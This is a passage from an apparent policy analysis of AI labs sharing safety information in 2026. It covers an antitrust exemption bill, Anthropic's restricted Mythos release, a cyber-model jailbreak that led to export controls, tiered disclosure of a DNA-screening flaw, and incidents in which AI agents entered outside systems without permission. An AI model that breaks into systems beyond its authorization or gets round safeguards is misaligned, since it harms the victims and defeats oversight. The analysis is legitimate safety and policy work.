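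The bill doesn't require a lab that discovers a dangerous new capability to tell anyone, whether rivals, the government or the public. If several labs delay their models, they have to tell the Justice Department, but not the people who might be in danger or the software companies whose products need repairs. The bill also doesn't require anyone to publish the reason for a delay, even after the delay ends.

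It also wouldn't end the subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement of September 2026. The bill doesn't mention past conduct, and there is no public sign that the companies sent the Department a notice.

### The case for the exemption, and the case against

Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute, and his co-author Crane make the most detailed case for the bill, in Just Security. They disclose that they developed a similar proposal through the institute in 2025, and that the institute advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

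Schnabel and Crane argue mainly that legal uncertainty slows sharing. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models needs to contact her counterparts at once, but the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let her do so freely, and getting an opinion from the agencies often takes months. Schnabel and Crane concede that the 2015 law may not have changed very much what companies could legally do. They think it helped by making clear what was legal, and that AI labs need the same help, especially small ones with few lawyers and no place in the Forum.

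The bill might save less time than its sponsors hope. A researcher can't easily judge whether her purpose is "exclusive" or her rival's controls are "reasonable", so her employer will still want a lawyer involved. But the lawyer could approve a standard procedure once and let researchers follow it, which would be better than reviewing every email.

The argument about delay is stronger. An executive order asks developers to give the government a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release, and earlier reports had suggested 90 days. A company that offered 90 days alone would give its rivals an extra two months to win customers. If all the leading companies offered 90 days, none would fall behind, but they can't safely agree to do that now.

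Critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Both pieces respond to the campaign that followed Amodei's September essay, not to the details of the July bill. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The July bill covers a narrow set of risks, but it allows companies a wide range of responses to them.

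AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in July before the sponsors introduced the bill, explains how cooperation could turn into a cartel without anyone lying about safety. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Investments also tie the largest companies together. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic. Such owners may gain from less competition even without an explicit deal.

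Supporters can point to the bill's requirements that companies write to the Justice Department before they start sharing, which a cartel wouldn't normally do, and prove their good faith. Slater, who chairs competition policy at the think tank American Compass, accepts that sharing between rivals "can create competition risk" but thinks the bill keeps that risk small. Schnabel and Crane consider abuse "highly unlikely".

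That confidence seems justified for exchanges of information, but less so for delays. The bill preserves customers' right to sue over anything it doesn't exempt, but they can't sue over an agreement they have never heard of. Only the Department would reliably know about a delay, and it might lack the technical staff to judge whether the claimed danger is real. The example of Lab C makes it hard to dismiss the risk that companies will pass off an ordinary delay as a safety precaution.

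Congress could reduce this risk and still keep the exemption. It could limit each delay to 90 days unless the companies send a new notice, let the Department show notices to CAISI, and require a short public summary once a delay ends. The summary could name the companies and the type of risk but leave out any detail that would help an attacker.

### Latta's amendment and the earlier Senate version

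The bill grew out of attempts to add an exemption to the defence bill. Congress passes the defence bill every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. Latta drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in June. Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July. The Congressional Record reproduces their amendment in an entry headed *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the separate bill, which goes further.

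| Feature | Latta's amendment (June) | Schiff and Banks's amendment (13 July) | Separate bill (23 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects when labs delay a model | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate the delay | The same | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the antitrust division |
| What must have an exclusive purpose | The use of the information or assistance | The information or assistance | The whole action |

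The change to the delay clause is important because it removes doubt about whether labs can bind themselves to a delay. Under either amendment, three labs could clearly discuss how a 60-day hold might work. It is less clear whether they could then bind themselves to it, because the text protects the exchange and doesn't mention agreements.

Latta's amendment would also end the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC "determines" that companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. Under the bill, a court would decide whether the companies had proved their case. Labs would find Latta's version much harder to rely on, since a new administration could take a different view of an old agreement. But his version would give the FTC notice of a delay, so a second agency could question the companies' account.

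### Did it get into the defence bill?

Latta's amendment probably did not pass the House. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The article's summary of the technology provisions includes a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department but no antitrust exemption. Latta introduced the separate bill the next day, and he would have had less need for it if his amendment had just passed.

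Sources conflict on what happened in the Senate. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, although the headline uses the weaker word "sought". The official record shows that Schiff and Banks's amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that they had filed it but the Senate had not taken it up. The Senate's vote on 14 July to begin debate on the defence bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed.

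Both descriptions could be right. Senate leaders often collect agreed changes in a single "manager's amendment". Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) circulated a report on 15 July that this package would include three bills on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If the senators had also got the exemption into the package, their colleagues had agreed to it but had not voted on it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

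House and Senate leaders negotiated the final defence bill that autumn. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that they had approved adding the three China bills and might release the full text within days. The exemption was not one of the three. It could be elsewhere in the package, since the text is not yet public, but there is no public evidence that it is.

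The separate bill has made little visible progress. The Senate sent its version to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed no further action a month later. Both versions will expire if they don't pass before the new Congress meets, which Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says is on 3 January 2027.

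The sponsors could then start again, and the November elections may have helped them. Schiff and Whitesides belong to the party that will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Whitesides will also help lead a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, alongside Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who cosponsored the bill. The caucus already has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write AI legislation.

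## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A lab needs no antitrust exemption to hold back its own model, because it makes that decision alone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It would instead give the model to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

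### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine.

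Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level of capability soon, perhaps including some who would not take precautions, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It also had no safeguards it trusted. A programmer checking their own code and an attacker studying someone else's ask a model for almost the same thing, so a filter that blocks one tends to block both.

Rivals and attackers learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, which is an example of what Bostrom called an "idea hazard". But Anthropic would have struggled to recruit about 50 organizations in secret, and its warning also led companies outside the programme to check their code with models already on sale.

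### The partners and their terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models that compete with Claude, but they also sell Claude through their cloud services and maintain software that much of the world depends on. OpenAI and Meta, the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the named partners.

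On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic looked for organizations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

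Partners may use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They may also stage attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send the model and $125 per million it generates.

At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. They had asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But the rule meant that a partner that found a flaw in a widely used open-source component could not freely warn companies outside the programme that also used it. Anthropic relaxed the rule in May. Quartz (2026) reports that partners can now share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers, other companies and the public, as long as they follow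 the usual standards for disclosing flaws.

In October Anthropic replaced this invitation list with an application process that has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets individual researchers apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Organizations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for Specialized Access, while Glasswing members move to it automatically. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

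OpenAI had chosen a similar system earlier. By June it was already vetting security researchers and organizations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Both companies now sell a more restricted product to the public than to people they have vetted. At first, though, Anthropic had no public version of Mythos Preview, so organizations it didn't pick couldn't use the model.

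### How a flaw reaches the people who can fix it

A partner can repair its own code, but Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that other people maintain, often as volunteers. It reports the flaws it finds through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software industry's standard procedure. The finder tells the maintainer about a flaw privately and sets a deadline for a fix, known as a patch. The finder publishes the details once users have had time to install the patch. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder normally publishes anyway, because otherwise a maintainer could ignore the flaw for years while users assumed they were safe.

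Maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, to 30 days for those rated critical or high and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is close to a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims for a seven-day deadline. After a patch comes out, it normally holds back the full technical details for 30 days.

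Anthropic passes some findings to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes the report. This takes skilled people and is the slowest part of Anthropic's side of the process. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers, some of whom have asked to receive findings unchecked. These arrive faster but include more false alarms.

Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon have similar models, because those models are likely to find the same flaws. But they will be hard on volunteers. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Anthropic does promise in its policy to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of flaws. In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared response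 team for critical open-source projects with a single disclosure process. Its roughly 20 founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### What the model found and what maintainers have fixed

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies have not published a combined count of their repairs, so the best repair figures are for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November.

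| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 percent as real. However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review, so some will be false alarms. The 94 percent also includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix.

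The patch count is probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but the gap is still large. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched. At the time, maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that some November totals are lower than October's because it found that many of its reports described the same bugs and stopped counting the duplicates.

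### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, is the same model with filters that send risky cyber requests to a weaker model. A week earlier Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Fable 5's filters held up well in FAR.AI's July test, but outsiders can't tell how Anthropic decided they were ready.

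Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions for everyone within hours.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and, in one case, had the model write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and an investor in Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic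 replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but, as a side effect, refuses harmless coding requests more often.

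On 26 June Commerce let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the government. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### When telling a colleague counts as an export

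Export law reached Anthropic's own staff through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled code in San Francisco, the law treats her employer as having shipped it to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

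Commerce can impose such a control on one company by private letter, with no public rule or warning. But it is doubtful that it can control the use of a model this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends questions and gets answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce has said that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. It might reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

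Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, at least for the weights and perhaps for dangerous answers. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. Commerce's June letter took the wider view. The passage quoted by Tech Policy Press lifted the licence requirement for listed organizations and their foreign employees, as if each employee's use of Mythos 5 were an export. A legal-technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

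The rule complicates the sharing of secrets between labs, because the export regulations exempt software that its owner has made widely available but not software shared selectively. A lab that sends controlled source code to a rival's safety team for a test may therefore need to know the nationality of everyone who opens it, though it might not if it had published the code. Most jailbreaks are probably not controlled technology, but Commerce can change what needs a licence at short notice. Its order barred some of the engineers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

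The episode could also discourage labs from testing each other's models. One company's researchers found a jailbreak in another's product, and within days the product was no longer available. The government may have had good reasons for acting, but a lab that receives such a report will now wonder who else has received it.

### How much time withholding buys

A restricted release works only until someone else offers the same skill without restrictions. The most worrying case is an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. If that holds, an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026, counting from 7 April.

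It may take longer, because the estimate describes a general trend and Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. But defenders can't base their plans on when many companies will catch up, because a single careless release would be enough to cause harm.

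By 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Since May they had received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic never reported another. This estimate is rough because the totals miss some patches and include some false alarms. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong.

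Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool based on a model that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The months of restricted release therefore most helped organizations with engineers to spare. Money and help with patches would probably do more for volunteers than another month of secrecy. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a fund in August that provides $35 million of free Claude use. Volunteers still have to find time to review what Claude writes.

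### Who stays exposed and who gains

Critics complained from the start that a few dozen large organizations could see their weaknesses before anyone else. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* argues that the looser sharing rules made this worse, because outsiders still depend on what partners choose to tell them. A small hospital, for example, gets the repaired version of Windows or Linux, but nobody has checked the scheduling program its contractor wrote.

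Anthropic answers that it began with software that billions of people rely on, so fixing it protects many people who never use the model. It has also given some of the partners' tools to outside security teams that asked for them. But it concedes that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced capabilities. About 200 had them in June. The choice of partners was defensible for the first few weeks, when Anthropic had few people to check applicants, but became harder to defend over the following months.

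The partners also gained a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their competitors had to wait for access. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests they thought it valuable. Because Anthropic chose the partners on its own, excluded firms may have little remedy under antitrust law.

Anthropic has put some limits on this advantage. Under its October rules, approved organizations could use the models on their own systems but needed separate permission to do security work for customers, and Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products built on the models. These limits also protect Anthropic, which sells its own security product. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also choose the recipients,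 which would be fairer than letting a company that earns money from the recipients choose them.

### Whether outsiders can check the danger

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details.

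Anthropic replies that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. As a partial solution, it publishes a list with a hash of each finding's full description. When it later releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, the hash can't show that a finding is serious, since a hash of nonsense looks just like a hash of a real flaw. It also doesn't prove the listed date, which Anthropic takes from its own records and which can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. The security company VulnCheck examined the list after five months and found many discrepancies, as well as misleading dates caused by updating the list in occasional batches. VulnCheck still considered tools like Claude very useful for finding flaws.

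Tests by other organizations give better evidence about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on two simulations of long, multistep cyberattacks, and Anthropic reports that it was the first model to complete both. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

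Schneier seems right about simple flaws. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report showed that much weaker models, at least one of them Chinese, could find some of the same flaws. He is probably wrong about the hardest work, turning flaws into a complete attack. That is the skill Anthropic had the best reason to withhold.

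## A flaw in DNA-order screening, disclosed in tiers

In 2023 two Microsoft scientists found a weakness in the software meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. As with Anthropic's software flaws, publishing it immediately would have helped attackers before anyone had a fix.

Biologists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience or Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). The company checks who the customer is and screens the order with software that mostly looks for similarity to known toxins and other dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls this screening a critical control point, because a harmful design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

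AI protein-design tools weaken the check because they can propose a protein that the software doesn't recognize but that may do the same job as a known one. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) showed that the screening software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins redesigned this way. The design tools were open source, so nobody could withdraw them or add a safeguard to every copy. The companies that make and use screening software therefore most needed to know about the flaw.

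### Who learned of the flaw, and when

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin. They wrote an internal report, which *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, dates to 27 October 2023. They also asked the heads of Twist and IDT to test whether their companies' screening would catch the altered versions. Neither company's screening detected them.

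| When | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Twist, IDT and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government |
| The next ten months or so | A small team of screening experts, who worked on repairs |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out many details |
| October 2025 | The public, through the *Science* paper, with some material available only on application |

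An official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the software term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and formed a response team like those that handle urgent software flaws. The team included people from Twist and IDT, and from RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid, which work on screening.

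Jake Beal of RTX BBN asked whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. This rule is sensible because such a person gains little from being told and may be able to help. Microsoft's account stresses confidentiality but doesn't describe a contract, so it is unclear what would have happened to a member who leaked the work.

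The screening companies needed the actual altered sequences to test a fix. Wittmann told the Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But the patch was made with ricin in mind, and the team spent the following months checking whether it worked for other proteins.

The team then told the wider consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and runs biosecurity at Twist, said in October 2025 that members were grateful to hear of the problem and the solution together. He also co-wrote the paper, so his account isn't independent. By that October, the consortium had grown to more than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries.

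Because of the wait, companies outside the small team didn't know for most of a year that their software might miss such orders, so they had no special reason to look harder at a suspicious customer. Microsoft could have given them a general warning sooner. But telling dozens of companies would have made a leak much more likely, and the companies could have done little about the software until a tested repair was ready. Withholding the details for ten months seems defensible, but withholding a general warning for that long seems less so.

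Coordinated vulnerability disclosure follows much the same order, but the repairs came far faster here than for most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. A handful of organizations with paid staff maintained the screening tools, and they had one kind of flaw to deal with instead of thousands. The incentives were also better. The project had used EvoDiff, an open-source design tool from Microsoft's researchers, so the finding reflected on Microsoft too, but it was easier to report because the gap was in other organizations' screening software. The DNA companies compete with one another, but a warning about screening doesn't reveal a rival's prices or plans.

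### What the repairs caught

The team extended the test from ricin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It produced roughly 70,000 altered versions and used software to estimate which were most likely to keep the original protein's function, since those were the most important for the screening tools to catch.

Before the repairs, the four tools performed very differently. Wittmann said that in some cases they flagged "barely anything" among the most likely versions. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in their December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that after the repairs the tools caught an average of 97 percent of these versions.

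An average can hide a weak tool. If three tools each caught 99 percent of dangerous sequences and the fourth caught 91 percent, the average would be 97 percent, but the fourth would miss nine times as many as any of the others. An attacker who knew which DNA company used the fourth tool would order from that company.

All of this work was done on computers and nobody made the altered toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. The software predicts a protein's shape, but a protein with the right predicted shape may still not work. The study therefore proved that the screening had a gap, but not that someone could have used the gap to obtain a working toxin.

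Later evidence is mildly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that tried the approach with harmless proteins. The study suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that still work and also evade the repaired software. If so, many of the sequences in the missed 3 percent might not work. But results for harmless proteins may not hold for toxins, and the design tools are improving.

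The 2026 study also gave the repaired screening tools a harder test. Two of the four did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, each of which staff have to investigate while a legitimate customer waits. Newer versions of both did better. The study identifies the toolmakers only by number, which keeps attackers from picking out the weakest tool but also keeps DNA companies from using the results to choose one.

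Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired tools work against widely used design software, but warn that they would fail if AI learned to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no software yet does this reliably enough for everyday use. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper arguing for such software, proposes starting with toxins because they are the easiest to handle. Diggans wants researchers to repeat the original study every six months, since the AI tools it used were already two years old when the *Science* paper came out.

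A repair to screening software also protects only the orders that the software screens. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, may bypass the checks that DNA companies carry out. Diggans explained that a 2024 US framework, which the government was rewriting when he spoke, relied on research funding to encourage screening. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reports that the Institute for Progress and one other organization led an open letter asking Congress to require screening. Such a law would do more about companies that don't screen at all than any further improvement to the software.

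### How the tiers work

Deciding what to publish was harder than repairing the software. Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years on that question. Some of the experts it consulted wanted everything published so that others could build on the work, and some wanted as little as possible released. When the team submitted its paper to *Science* with some details missing, the peer reviewers asked for them.

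The authors chose tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. For each kind of material, they asked whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier. This test let them publish more than they had in the preprint. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and another of the paper's authors, described three tiers for the material they withheld.

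| What the tier holds | How it could help an attacker | What a scientist can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered protein sequences | Saves the work of producing them | Test other screening software on the same set |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Shows which ones got through | Check the detection rates |
| The computer code | Provides a ready-made way to produce more | Rerun the study exactly or extend it easily |

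Applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and reason for wanting the material. Those without a recognized institution can explain why. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. Alexanian said the process should admit most people with a good reason. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply.

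Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the project gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and reviewing requests indefinitely. A three-year grant, by contrast, could run out and leave nobody to release or protect the data. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization can take over.

The rules also allow IBBIS to declassify material once it is no longer dangerous. That could happen when every DNA company's software catches the listed sequences, although a single company running an old version would keep the list useful to an attacker. The people who guard the material may also be slow to release it, since they would be blamed for a mistake and get little credit for openness. Fixed review dates would help, with someone required to explain why each item should stay restricted.

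### What scientists lose

Scientists normally check a result by repeating the work. Anyone can read the *Science* paper's main findings, but a researcher who doubts the 97 percent figure needs the restricted record of what each tool flagged. They could make their own altered proteins with open-source tools, as Microsoft did, but would need the screening companies' help to test them.

The case for withholding is therefore strongest for that record, because it would show an attacker which designs had escaped detection. An attacker couldn't easily learn this without placing suspicious orders. The case is weaker for the sequences alone. The team assumed that people with the right skills could repeat the experiment within hours, so withholding the sequences mainly slows down less skilled people. Alexanian said only that having them "maybe" makes an attacker's life a bit easier.

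Too much secrecy can also weaken the warning. Alexanian said that researchers who had committed to responsible protein design found the work more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data. A scientist who sees no evidence may reasonably conclude that the danger is exaggerated and do nothing about it.

Tiered access handles this better than the hashes Anthropic publishes for its unpatched flaws, because a qualified sceptic can apply to IBBIS and examine the evidence now. The sceptic must also be free to report the result, so the confidentiality agreement should let them publish a different detection rate, or say that the original analysis was wrong, as long as they keep the dangerous sequences secret.

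Independent checks matter here because the people who produced the evidence also have a stake in it. Employees of companies that make or use screening tools helped write both studies. Largely the same team wrote the 2026 study and again placed the data with IBBIS. Since an IBBIS employee helped write both papers, the committee should leave decisions about the team's critics to people who had no part in the work.

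The arrangement seems worthwhile for this flaw. It keeps the most useful material from casual attackers and requires some paperwork from a well-connected biosecurity researcher. The burden is greater for a student or a scientist at a little-known institution, who may give up if a decision takes months. The best measures of whether the system works would be the number of applications, the share that IBBIS rejects and the time it takes to decide.

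Other organizations are adopting the same idea for AI tools as well as data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to the level of risk. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans stricter identity checks for users of the riskier parts of its pandemic-preparedness system. If each organization sets up its own committee, a scientist who needs several tools or datasets will have to prove the same things to each one. The organizations could avoid much of this repetition by accepting one another's identity checks while deciding separately whether each use is justified.

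## The agent incidents of 2026 and the cost of late disclosure

In the summer of 2026 several AI labs had to report things their own models had already done, whereas Microsoft's scientists had warned about something an attacker might do. In each case AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) got into an outside organization's computer systems without permission while a lab was testing or training the agents. Several victims hadn't noticed, so they couldn't start repairs until somebody told them.

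### Who knew what, and when

In the discovery column below, the gap in brackets counts from the event. In the later columns it counts from the discovery.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the lab | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days after it began) | 20 July (same day) | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July (1 day) |
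| Anthropic and three organizations | April onwards | 24 July (3 to 4 months after the earliest) | 27 July (3 days), except one it couldn't reach | Not stated | 30 July (6 days) |
| Meta and one organization | Not stated | By late July | Given, date not stated | Not stated | 5 August (about a week) |
| Google and three companies | May | By late July (2 to 3 months) | Given, date not stated | Given, date not stated | 18 September (about 7 weeks) |
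| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | The same email | 24 September (43 days) |

The companies supplied most of these dates. For Meta and Google, the discovery dates come from Irregular, the contractor that ran both tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular's statement that it notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Either lab may have found out earlier on its own.

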